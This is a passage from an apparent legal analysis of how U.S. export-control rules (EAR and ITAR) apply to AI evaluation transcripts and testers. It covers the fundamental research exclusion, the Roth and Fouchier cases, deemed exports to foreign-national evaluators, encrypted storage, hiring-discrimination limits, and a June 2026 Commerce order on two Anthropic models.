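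Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* presents the decision as confirmation that states may restrict such files. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* more accurately stresses that the decision concerns only what this company pleaded. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". In September 2026, the Court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

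A ruling on code would matter mainly for cyber evaluations. Test questions, grading guides and most transcripts are in ordinary English, so they count as speech without having to pass the Third Circuit's threshold test. The harder question is how much justification the government needs before it can require a license to publish them.

The government's best reply is that the ITAR control information because of what it can do, regardless of the author's opinions, and control only its export, so Americans remain free to share it with one another. The Ninth Circuit accepted this reasoning in *United States v. Mak* (2012), applying intermediate scrutiny and upholding the convictions of an engineer who had tried to get naval technical data to China. Davis's point about permanence also carries more weight here, because a working protocol for a modified pathogen could do far more damage than the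 plans for a plastic pistol and could not be recalled once published.

Publishers can answer that *Mak* was about covert delivery to one foreign government. Anything published online can reach foreign readers, so a ban on exporting becomes a ban on publishing. A licensing officer also has to read a text and decide what it teaches, so the rule is hard to describe as content-neutral. Even a court that agreed the government may stop a dangerous protocol could object to a licensing system without firm deadlines or judicial review, since the system also covers much harmless technical writing.

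The argument over publication is little help with the transfers that labs make most often. A lab that sends a confidential transcript to a paid foreign grader is not addressing the public, and *Mak* and the earlier *Edler* decision both treat the private export of technical data as something the government may license. A lab that keeps its material secret should plan to comply with the licensing rules rather than count on a court to strike them down.

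## When the fundamental research exclusion applies

The exclusions for published information cover what people can already read. The fundamental research exclusion also covers research still under way, so a university group can discuss unpublished results with foreign colleagues without a license. Despite the name, applied research qualifies too. The main test is whether the researchers are free to publish what they find.

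### Where the exclusion came from

The definition dates from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology from universities and federal laboratories. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), cites a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson. The study found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

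The directive therefore told agencies to leave the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and to classify anything that national security required them to control. Agencies had to consider classification before awarding a grant, so that researchers would know the terms before they began. The drafters allowed other restrictions only "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Because export control laws are statutes, that phrase still allowed considerable restriction. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

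The policy outlasted the Cold War. *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* (Rice, 2001), written when Rice was national security adviser, confirmed that it would remain in effect while the new administration reviewed its export policies. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts, also cites a May 2010 Defense Department memorandum meant to keep the department from restricting fundamental research results. But the directive only instructs federal agencies about research they fund. A company that tests a model with its own money has to rely on the export regulations, which use different modified versions of the directive's definition.

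### Who may claim it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (EAR § 734.8) does not limit the exclusion to any type of institution. One of its notes refers to a "researcher, institution or company". A corporate safety team, a nonprofit or someone working alone can therefore claim the exclusion.

The ITAR's version of the exclusion is much narrower. It covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States (22 CFR 120.34(a)(8)). Berkeley Lab counts itself as a university for this purpose because the University of California's governing board manages it. An AI company cannot make that argument.

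Guides for university staff tend to blur this difference. The University of Hawaii cites both rules but describes a single exclusion for accredited U.S. institutions. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* excludes research conducted abroad. Both limits are in the ITAR, but neither is in the text of section 734.8. The guides are safe for a university to follow, but a company that followed them would give up an exclusion it may be entitled to.

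### Freedom to publish

Whether research is "intended to be published" under section 734.8 depends mostly on whether anyone can stop the researchers from publishing it, rather than on their state of mind. Results qualify "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them without restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that research intended for publication counts even if no journal ever accepts it.

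The words "to the extent" also suggest that a team can divide its results. Methods and scores it plans to publish can qualify for the exclusion even if it keeps the transcripts confidential.

The ITAR may not allow that division. University research stops being fundamental if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing information "resulting from the project or activity". Under a literal reading, a restriction on one appendix could disqualify the whole project. The ITAR also define public domain information as information "which is published", and it is unclear whether that definition protects unpublished results. Universities generally assume it does, and the exclusion would accomplish very little otherwise.

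| Condition on the research | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Brief delay to protect patent rights | Allowed if the review has no other purpose | Not addressed |
| Sponsor checks the draft for confidential information it supplied | Allowed if the review has no other purpose | Not addressed |
| Sponsor can veto findings | Exclusion lost until the restriction ends | Exclusion lost |
| Federal funder must approve publication or bars foreign participants | Exclusion lost until the team satisfies the controls and can publish freely | Exclusion lost |
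| Contract includes a general reminder about export laws | No effect | Not addressed |

A sponsor's review for proprietary information is acceptable under the EAR because it protects something the sponsor had before the research began. For example, an AI developer that tells a university group how an unreleased model works may check the group's paper for those details, and the group can still publish everything it discovered. But if the developer can also remove a finding that the model gives dangerous advice, it controls the results, and the exclusion no longer covers them.

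National security limits usually concern the results or the people who may see them. An agency might require its approval before publication, forbid the team to show drafts to non-citizens, or keep non-citizens off the project. Once researchers accept such a term, they cannot use the exclusion while the term lasts, however basic the science. The EAR make an exception for scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research center, whose employers may review their papers under any appropriate system. A scientist at a national laboratory may therefore keep the exclusion under a review that would disqualify an outside contractor.

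A team can also voluntarily submit its work to the U.S. government for review. The EAR treat that research as intended for publication when the team releases it in line with the review and any resulting controls. This helps with the parts that are published, but not with any passage the team removes at the reviewers' request.

### Results and inputs

The exclusion covers what a project produces, but not controlled information that someone supplies for the project. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, states this limit for both regimes. The University of Hawaii calls the two kinds of information "output data" and "input data".

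An evaluation can mix research results with controlled material on a single page. If a developer sends a university group an unpublished grading guide that falls under ECCN 1E001, the university needs a license before it shows the guide to a Chinese doctoral student in the group. The student may see the scores without a license if the group intends to publish them. The transcripts are also products of the research, but if an evaluator pasted part of the guide into a prompt, that part is still not a research result.

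Unpublished know-how is harder to classify as an input or a result. A question writer may remember a laboratory remedy from an earlier job and build a test item around it. The remedy looks like an input because it did not arise during the evaluation, but the finding that a model could or could not supply it is clearly a result. Under the EAR, this problem remains if the writer and the team plan to keep the item secret, but not if they intend to publish it, because the provision for drafts also covers material sent to researchers conducting fundamental research.

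### *United States v. Roth*

John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing data from a military project with foreign graduate students and taking some of it to China. Roth consulted for Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which he owned a minority share, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011). *Government's Trial Brief*, by Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, states that the company had two contracts with the munitions directorate of the Air Force Research Lab. The company was developing plasma actuators, devices that control the flight of small drones.

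The contract for the second phase barred foreign nationals from the project, and Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging the export controls. He still proposed two of his graduate assistants, including Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. The company planned to keep Dai on campus and away from the controlled data, but Dai eventually received the project's weekly reports and worked with a test device the company had developed for the project.

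Roth later wanted an Iranian student to take over from Dai. A university administrator referred him to the export control officer, and Roth told her that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. In May 2006, he flew there with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports, and a laptop containing a weapons proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address.

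A jury convicted a retired university professor of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of unlicensed exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* reports that the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet connected to any military aircraft, because the next flight tests would use a commercial one. The Sixth Circuit held that the controls apply at every stage of a project whose final objective is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the USML. Roth took that question to the Supreme Court without success.

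The Sixth Circuit did not analyze the fundamental research exclusion, so the case offers little guidance on close calls. Roth's work clearly fell outside the exclusion because the ITAR does not extend it to research under a federal contract that bars foreign participants. The court's reasoning about final objectives is also hard to apply to safety testing, where nobody intends to build the weapon. The case is more relevant to safety testing for its lesson about warnings. Under the jury instruction that the court approved, a good-faith belief that an export is lawful defeats a criminal charge, but a research director who has just overruled the company's export lawyer would struggle to convince a jury that they held that belief.

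### Applying the rules to evaluation teams

A corporate safety team can use the EAR exclusion for methods, scores and examples that it plans to publish. However, most companies can stop their staff from publishing, and section 734.8 does not make clear whether that power, if unused, still means the researchers are not "free to publish". The team would be in a much stronger position if the company committed in writing, at the start of a project, to release specified results. For anything on the USML, the team has no fundamental research exclusion, because its employer is not a university.

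Nonprofit evaluators face the same ITAR problem. Under the EAR, a nonprofit that writes its own questions, funds its own work and publishes everything has about as strong a claim to the exclusion as any university. But it usually needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the access agreement may let the developer read the report before publication. A review for trade secrets fits the proprietary-review provision if the developer counts as a "sponsor of research", which is uncertain if it contributed access but no money. The nonprofit would lose the exclusion for any findings the developer has the right to delete.

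If a university group signs a lab's confidentiality agreement, whether the exclusion still applies depends on what the agreement covers. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that signing any such agreement "related to research" would make the research subject to export controls. That is stricter than the EAR require, since an agreement that protects only the disclosing lab's own information leaves the results unrestricted. The warning is sound for ITAR material, though, because paragraph (a)(8) does not expressly allow proprietary review. The paragraph also refers to restrictions that "the University or its researchers" accept, so a professor who signs a side letter without telling the university could forfeit the exclusion for everyone on the project.

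A federally funded project that needs approval to publish loses the exclusion just when collaborators most want to exchange drafts. Under the EAR, it can regain the exclusion once the team has satisfied the government's controls and may publish freely. The ITAR reach a similar result through a separate exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993). After the responsible agency approves technical data for unlimited public release, anyone may export it without a license, even if nobody publishes it. Until then, the team must treat a draft containing controlled information like any other controlled document.

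In the last case, a team plans in good faith to publish everything, then finds that a model has solved a serious production problem for a listed pathogen and decides to withhold the solution. Under a note to section 734.8, technology within the scope of the EAR becomes subject to the regulations "once a decision is made" to keep it restricted or proprietary. The wording implies that the team could lawfully email the solution to foreign colleagues before the decision, but may need a license to send them the same file afterwards.

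The note does not define what counts as a decision. A team may argue for weeks about whether to publish, and may have stopped intending to publish well before anyone writes a memo. It is safer to stop sharing the finding abroad when the argument starts. If the team later changes its mind and removes the restriction, the exclusion applies again.

The same choice is harder to classify at a university working with ITAR technical data, where the question is unsettled. A group that withholds a finding on its own initiative has not obviously "accepted" a restriction from anyone, so it could argue that the project is still fundamental research. The government could answer that information the group will never publish is not "ordinarily published".

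### The penalty for caution

Under the EAR, a team can talk freely with foreign colleagues about its research if, before anyone knows the results, it promises to publish everything. The exclusion does not cover dangerous findings that the team has promised to withhold. This gives researchers a reason to avoid discussing publication risks early, which is when biosecurity experts most want that discussion.

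Information that American researchers do not share through open publication becomes subject to export control. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article about the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus, concludes that they would then need a license even to discuss it with people abroad. The article adds that in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu research, these controls would have kept information from health partners who work through the World Health Organization.

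That overstates the present rule, because most pathogen technology can go to Australia Group members without a license even when the exclusion does not apply. The objection remains strong for countries outside the group, including some where dangerous flu strains circulate.

A team can reduce the penalty by separating its outputs from the start into methods and scores for publication and restricted transcripts that it handles as controlled. The EAR's wording supports this separation, which preserves the exclusion for everything except the hazardous details. However, a foreign specialist would need those details to check the team's conclusions.

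### The Fouchier litigation

The bird flu dispute also led to the best-known European court ruling on these questions. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had made an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The U.S. National Institutes of Health had funded the work. That December, a U.S. biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* publish the paper only if certain details of the method were removed. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing a revised manuscript, though a third of its members still objected.

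The Dutch government then announced that Fouchier needed an export license to send the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. The European Union's 2009 dual-use regulation, since replaced, controlled highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and related technology. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, describes this as the first time a government in Europe had required researchers to get a license before submitting a paper to an international journal. The maximum penalty was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

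Fouchier applied under protest and received the license on April 27, 2012. The paper appeared in June. In a letter to parliament that September, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), three Dutch ministers described the license as the product of careful coordination but conceded that the government had no policy for handling dual-use research from application to publication.

Erasmus challenged the requirement itself in court. It relied on two exemptions in the EU regulation, one for information in the public domain and one for "basic scientific research". The regulation defined such research as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

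On September 20, 2013, the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It reasoned that judges should read the exemptions narrowly because preventing the spread of weapons was a priority of the regulation. It found that the methods were not already public, because Fouchier's team had gone beyond known techniques and the journal's interest in the paper was a sign of novelty. The court also found that the work was not basic research, because it considered making the virus airborne a practical goal. It added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their own work was basic, since that would undermine the state's duty under a United Nations resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

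In *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), Fouchier told CIDRAP News that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would now need licenses across the EU. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, found it odd that a system meant for tangible items on a list was being applied to a manuscript.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in the summer of 2015 (published accounts give dates from June 18 to July 15). It held that the lower court should not have ruled on the case, because Fouchier had asked for a license and received it, and so had no remaining legal interest. The appeal court therefore did not decide whether the research was basic. The Dutch government still believed that the litigation had vindicated its approach, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*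 (2015).

Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told the same site that scientists generally assumed they still had to ask for a license. Anyone who wanted a ruling on the merits would have to go to court before applying, or after a refusal. In a presentation that August, *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), he described a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for licensing publications.

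The American test, in section 734.8, differs from the one the Haarlem court applied. A practical goal does not disqualify research, and a plan to publish in *Science* would have counted strongly in Fouchier's favor. If an American team had followed the advisory board's first recommendation, any controlled details it cut from the paper would have become subject to the EAR.

The European definition could be stricter for AI evaluators. Most of them test a model to decide whether it is safe to release, which looks like a "specific practical aim". If other courts followed the Haarlem court's reasoning, a Dutch institute that contributed controlled biological information to such a test could need a license to send its results to California, even if it planned to publish all of them.

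## Foreign-national evaluators and the deemed export rule

If a transcript is on one of the control lists and no exclusion applies, the reader's citizenship, immigration status and location determine whether showing it to them is an export and, if so, to which country. A lab that gets this wrong may give access to someone who needs a license or turn away someone whom export law treats the same as a citizen.

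### Who counts as a foreign person

The current ITAR test for individuals uses the term "protected individual" from 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an immigration statute whose main purpose is to stop employers from discriminating by citizenship status. The term covers citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and asylees, but not people with pending asylum claims or people on work or student visas, however long they have lived in the country.

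The ITAR's definition of a foreign person is clumsily worded. It covers anyone who is not a permanent resident "or" not a protected individual, so a literal reading would include an asylee without a green card. Under the accepted reading, anyone who is either a permanent resident or a protected individual is a U.S. person. The EAR use the same test. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its older term "foreign national" with "foreign person" and explained that the new term mirrors the ITAR's.

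For companies, the place of incorporation matters, so the Delaware subsidiary of a British testing firm is a U.S. person but its London parent is not. A lab in California can send a transcript to the subsidiary without exporting it, but the subsidiary exports it if it then shows the transcript to a British employee on a visa. An American who works for a foreign government's institute is also a U.S. person, but if they receive the transcript on the institute's behalf, the lab has in effect given it to a foreign government.

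### When information is released

Under both regimes, letting a foreign person inspect something is a release only if the inspection reveals controlled information. In 2016, BIS gave the example of a person who sees a piece of equipment briefly and learns nothing about how to make it, which is not a release. It also stated that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Giving a Chinese engineer's account access to a folder of transcripts is therefore not a release under the EAR if the engineer never opens the folder.

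DDTC was slower to accept this. In *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms*, a review of the 2016 rules, the law firm Akin Gump noted that the two agencies had adopted the same definition of "release", but that BIS's explanation seemed to conflict with DDTC's historic approach to access. The Department of State published a final rule that September. The law firm Steptoe reported in *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer* that the rule's preamble confirmed that a release occurs only if a foreign person actually accesses the data, and not through theoretical access alone. Steptoe called this a notable change in a long-standing interpretation.

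A lab still has to be able to show that nobody opened the folder, and without access logs it may have a good legal argument but no evidence to support it.

A separate rule covers "access information," a term the Department of State created in 2019 for decryption keys, network access codes, passwords and anything else that opens encrypted technical data. A lab needs authorization before it gives a foreign person access information that can let them view the data. The law firm Wiley's alert, *US State Department Opens the Door to Use Encryption Carve Out*, quotes DDTC's warning that handing over a password without authorization is itself a violation. If the recipient then gets into the data, that may be a separate violation.

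The EAR are less strict, because under the current Part 734 the Bureau of Industry and Security requires authorization to transfer access information only if the person transferring it has "knowledge" that an unauthorized release would result.

Suppose an administrator adds a Chinese contractor to the wrong encrypted folder and sends them the password, but the contractor never logs in. If the folder holds ITAR technical data, the lab has probably already committed a violation. If it holds EAR technology, the lab probably has not, because the administrator did not know that a release would follow. The ITAR's definition of access information refers only to encrypted data, so a password to an unencrypted folder may fall outside it. Few labs could use that argument, and any that did would have to admit they left the data unencrypted.

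### Which country counts

Under the EAR, the destination of a deemed export is the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR treat the release as an export to every country where the person currently holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship.

Under the EAR, the order in which a person obtains citizenship or permanent residency matters, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a general policy that the last status obtained governs. A Chinese citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British. A Canadian citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of Singapore counts as Singaporean and, because Singapore is outside the Australia Group, needs a license for technology that other Canadians may see without one. Commenters on the 2016 rule complained that it is hard to tell what "permanent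 residency" means in another country's law. BIS agreed that the complaint had merit but considered the issue too complex to resolve in that rule.

The EAR's test is easy to apply but can miss a close tie to an earlier country. The ITAR's test is too broad, because it counts even a citizenship that someone lost as a small child. The State Department came to share this criticism, and in February 2022 it proposed counting only the citizenships and residencies that a person holds now. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the department reasoned that a former status should not automatically turn a release into an export to that country. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, illustrated the proposal with a Haitian citizen who becomes Canadian. The EAR treat this person as Canadian, while the ITAR treat them as both Canadian and Haitian. Under the proposal,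 the ITAR would have treated them as only Canadian if they renounced their Haitian citizenship.

State has not adopted the change. In September 2026, the text still read "has held or holds citizenship".

### One transcript and a team of six

Suppose a lab in San Francisco wants six people to review one transcript. Five work in its office: a U.S. citizen, a green-card holder, an asylee from Iran, a British citizen on a work visa, and a Canadian citizen on a work visa who used to be a Chinese citizen. The sixth is a British colleague in London.

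The answers depend on what the transcript contains. In the EAR version, the transcript contains an unpublished method for growing a natural strain of a listed bacterium, which is technology under ECCN 1E001. In the ITAR version, it contains instructions for producing a modified agent listed on the USML.

| Reviewer | Is it an export? | EAR version | ITAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizen | No | No license | No approval needed |
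| Green-card holder | No | No license | No approval needed |
| Asylee from Iran | No | No license | No approval needed |
| British citizen on a work visa | Deemed export to the UK | No license | Approval needed |
| Canadian citizen, formerly Chinese | Deemed export to Canada (EAR) or to Canada and China (ITAR) | No license | Approval needed, and State would normally refuse |
| British colleague in London | Ordinary export to the UK | No license | Approval needed |

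The asylee's Iranian citizenship has no effect, because the nationality tests apply only to foreign persons. The lab may therefore show the ITAR version to an Iranian citizen with asylum, but it needs approval to show it to a citizen of one of the closest U.S. allies. This result makes more sense if the rule is meant to reflect people's commitment to the United States rather than the foreign policy of their home countries. The rule roughly assumes that permanent residents, refugees and asylees have made that commitment.

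The British and Canadian reviewers need no license for the EAR version because both countries belong to the Australia Group, although ricin would again be an exception. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the ITAR exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents, so those exemptions do not cover the ITAR version.

The Canadian reviewer is the hardest case because the ITAR treat a release to this person as an export to China as well as Canada, and State's policy is to deny licenses for China. Disclosing most ITAR violations is voluntary, but anyone who learns of a transfer to a country under such a policy must tell DDTC immediately. An accidental release to this reviewer would probably trigger that duty.

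Sending the file to the colleague in London is an actual export rather than a deemed one, because the file leaves the country. Under the ITAR, sending technical data abroad is an export even if the recipient is a U.S. citizen, though an exemption covers many transfers to Americans who work overseas for U.S. employers.

If someone reads the ITAR passage aloud to the whole team in a video meeting, the lab has made an export to each of the three foreign persons on the call, even if it never sent them the file.

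### When the evaluator asks the model directly

In the example, someone at the lab already has the transcript and decides who else will see it. In many evaluations, however, the foreign specialist types the prompts, so the first person to read the controlled answer may be the one who was not supposed to receive it, even though no American has shown it to them. Someone still has to be the exporter, because the exporter must get the license and is liable for failing to.

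The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model and gave the user access. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control" the sending of items abroad. A developer decides who may use the model and which safeguards apply, so it has that authority even if its control is imperfect. On this account, the user cannot be the exporter because the user is the recipient, and a developer would not escape civil liability by showing that the user had tricked the model.

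Just Security applies the same reasoning to labs' own staff. Models under development may be more capable than public versions and lack their safeguards, so a foreign employee could elicit controlled information from them in ordinary work. The institute recommends a technology control plan, a set of internal access rules.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a recipient cannot also be responsible for the release, since both sets of regulations allow for this. Section 734.15(b) of the EAR requires authorization for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", through access information "or otherwise". The ITAR similarly cover the use of a password to give access to a foreign person, "including yourself". BIS explained in 2016 that when someone breaks into a database and takes technology, the hacker has caused the release, not the person who stored the technology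 there. A developer could compare a user who defeats a model's safeguards to the hacker.

That comparison may help the operator of a public chatbot, but it is little help to a lab that runs evaluations, because the lab invited the specialist, supplied the account and asked for the most dangerous answer the model would give. BIS also noted that whoever stored the technology remains liable if they conspired with the person who took it, or knew that person would release it without a required license. A lab that hires a foreign biologist to elicit hazardous answers would find it hard to deny such knowledge. The self-release provisions are more worrying for the biologist, who could be personally liable alongside the lab.

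Another objection is that the EAR defines "exporter" in terms of sending items out of the country, which fits a freight shipment better than a model's answer on a screen in San Francisco. The lab also cannot "determine" the content of text before the model writes it. These are fair criticisms of the wording, but the deemed export rule already treats a conversation in an office as an export, and an employer is usually responsible for what it directs its staff to do. Neither agency has ruled on the question. The institute's conclusion is probably right for evaluations run by a lab's own staff, though its claim about recipients goes too far.

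The institute limits its argument to closed models that the developer also deploys, but outside contractors often test models too. If a contractor downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer does not control who enters the prompts. By the institute's reasoning about control, the contractor would then be the exporter. If the contractor uses a closed model through a developer-provided account, both companies have some control, and their contract should specify which of them checks the testers' nationalities. Such a clause would divide the cost between them but would not bind BIS or DDTC.

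A lab can avoid much of this uncertainty by having U.S. persons run the prompts and classify the transcripts before foreign specialists see them. This lowers the quality of the evaluation, because specialists who read the transcripts afterward cannot ask the model follow-up questions to check whether it understood the problem.

Sometimes the controlled knowledge comes from the foreign specialist. A British microbiologist who writes an answer key from memory receives nothing, so there is no release to them. But the finished key is an item in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR. If it falls under 1E001, the lab would need a license to show it to a Chinese colleague. The microbiologist would also be exporting the key by emailing a copy home to London, although for most pathogens this would not require a license.

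### Contractors and institutes abroad

A lab that sends a file to an overseas contractor or a foreign government's testing institute also has to consider who will see it there. If the institute shows the file to an employee from a third country, this is a deemed reexport under both regimes, and the same nationality tests apply as in the United States. Under the ITAR, even a release to a citizen of the institute's own country is a "retransfer" that the approval needs to cover.

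Section 734.20 of the EAR makes large exceptions. A release to a foreign colleague is not a deemed reexport if the institute may lawfully have the technology and the lab could have exported it to that colleague's country without a license or under a license exception. A British institute that receives a method for producing a listed virus can therefore show it to an Indian employee, because India is in the Australia Group.

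A Chinese employee of the same institute would have to qualify under a stricter provision. The institute must have effective procedures against diversion, and the release must take place where the institute is located or operates, or in the United States. The employee must also fit one of six situations. One is holding a security clearance from the British government. In another, the institute must obtain a nondisclosure agreement, keep records, and screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. Those contacts include regular travel, business relationships and a salary from such a country. An employee who has substantive contacts with people from these countries is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless BIS decides otherwise, so a researcher who goes to Beijing every year to work with colleagues there would probably fail the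 screening.

This provision covers only "permanent and regular" employees, which normally means people employed for at least a year. Contract staff can qualify if they work full time and exclusively for the institute under a long-term arrangement, so an academic who grades transcripts for three weeks does not qualify. Commenters asked BIS in 2016 to drop the one-year requirement, but BIS refused.

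The ITAR have a comparable exemption in section 126.18, where the Department of State consolidated its rules on foreign employers' dual-national and third-country staff in 2016. The exemption applies only after DDTC has approved the transfer to the institute itself. The ITAR definition of a regular employee is also narrower in a way that affects remote grading. It covers contract staff who work at the employer's facilities, while the EAR definition also covers those who work at a remote site the employer assigns.

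Both the EAR and the ITAR also regulate transfers to a new end user in the same country. Suppose the British institute gives a transcript to a university in Leeds. If the EAR require no license for the United Kingdom, the university can normally receive the file on the same terms. But if the lab sent it under a BIS license, a standard condition forbids the transfer unless that license or another EAR provision authorizes it. If the transcript is controlled under the ITAR, DDTC would have to approve the transfer to the university as well. Before sending anything, a lab should therefore ask a foreign institute which other organizations will see the material.

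Sending the graded transcript back to California is simpler. BIS has confirmed that returning an item to the United States is not a reexport.

### Encrypted files

Under both regimes, an email between two people in the United States is not an export if the recipient is a U.S. person. BIS explained in 2016 that this holds even if the email passes through servers in another country, such as Canada. Storing a file on a foreign server is treated differently, but both regimes have a carve-out for encrypted data.

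The data must be unclassified and encrypted from end to end, with cryptography that meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or is comparably strong. Nobody may intentionally store it in a country under a U.S. arms embargo. The ITAR also forbid sending it from such a country or to anyone in one. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) named Russia separately in this rule. The current text does not, but Russia is still on the ITAR's list of proscribed countries, so the change makes little practical difference.

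The "end to end" condition is the hardest to meet. The data has to be encrypted before it leaves the sender's security boundary, stay encrypted until it reaches the recipient's, and never be readable by a third party. Each boundary must lie within one country. A common cloud storage arrangement doesn't meet the condition because the storage company holds the keys. If a lab manages its own keys, it can keep its transcripts on a server in Ireland without this counting as an export.

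The carve-out helps less with automated grading. A model can only read unencrypted text, so a lab that sends transcripts to a grading model in a foreign data center has to decrypt them there. The decrypted transcripts fall outside the carve-out, even if no person at the data center looks at them.

The reader's nationality still matters when a file is encrypted. The carve-out covers sending and storing the file, but a British grader who decrypts it has received a release like any other. The ITAR make this more explicit by requiring the intended recipient to be the sender, a U.S. person in the United States, or someone authorized to receive the data. They also treat using a password to decrypt technical data abroad as a release. An American engineer who opens an ITAR-controlled transcript alone in a Toronto hotel room has therefore made an export. The exemption for Americans working overseas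 may cover it, but the engineer should check before traveling.

### The risk of hiring only citizens

A lab might respond to these rules by staffing its evaluations only with U.S. citizens. Neither export regime requires this. It would exclude the green-card holder and the asylee from the team of six, and it could violate the law on which the ITAR's definition of a U.S. person is based.

Section 1324b forbids employers with more than three employees to discriminate by citizenship status against protected individuals in hiring, recruiting or firing. An employer may prefer a citizen to an equally qualified noncitizen but may not refuse to consider the noncitizen. The section also makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. This can cover classified work, but the ITAR and the EAR do not trigger it, because they let permanent residents, refugees and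 asylees see the same unclassified data as citizens.

The Justice Department has enforced the rule against employers who misread export law. In 2018, the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay a $132,000 civil penalty after it limited a document review project to U.S. citizens with no other citizenship because it believed the ITAR required this. The project closely resembles transcript grading, since both involve hiring people for a short time to read sensitive documents.

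An employer can also make mistakes in how it checks a worker's status. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. According to the Justice Department, the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, and had combined its export control check with its work authorization check for new employees. The law limits which documents an employer may demand for the work authorization check, and the department advises employers to keep the two checks separate.

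These penalties are small for a large AI developer, but settlements can also require training and changes to hiring procedures. Enforcement varies with the administration. The department sued SpaceX in August 2023 for allegedly discouraging refugees and asylees from applying for jobs, and dropped the case in February 2025. The statute did not change, and rejected applicants can bring their own complaints.

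People on work visas have less protection because they are not "protected individuals" under section 1324b. They cannot bring a citizenship discrimination claim under that section, and a lab may decline to seek an export license for them. The lab still may not screen applicants by national origin. Rejecting a naturalized American because they were born in China would be unlawful, and export law does not justify it, since the ITAR's test of former citizenships does not apply to U.S. persons.

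When a lab petitions for an H-1B visa, the common visa for skilled workers, it must certify whether it needs an export license to release controlled technology to the worker. The lab may not know at that point that the worker will be grading transcripts a year later, so it should repeat the check when the work changes.

The job advertisement for a role that involves ITAR transcripts can require applicants to be U.S. persons and explain that the term includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and asylees. Limiting the role to U.S. citizens is usually unlawful if the work is unclassified.

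## The June 2026 Commerce order on Anthropic's models

Under the rules discussed so far, a foreign tester's access to a document depends on what it contains. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export law to two AI models themselves, so a foreign tester needed a license to use them regardless of what the tester asked.

### The order and its withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. According to a Washington Post report reposted by Rep. Liccardo's office, officials had recently considered export controls because a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic revoked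 the company's access.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce does not publish these letters. It had often used them for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Anthropic letter was far broader, requiring a license before the company sent either model "to any destination worldwide" or gave it to any foreign person anywhere, according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

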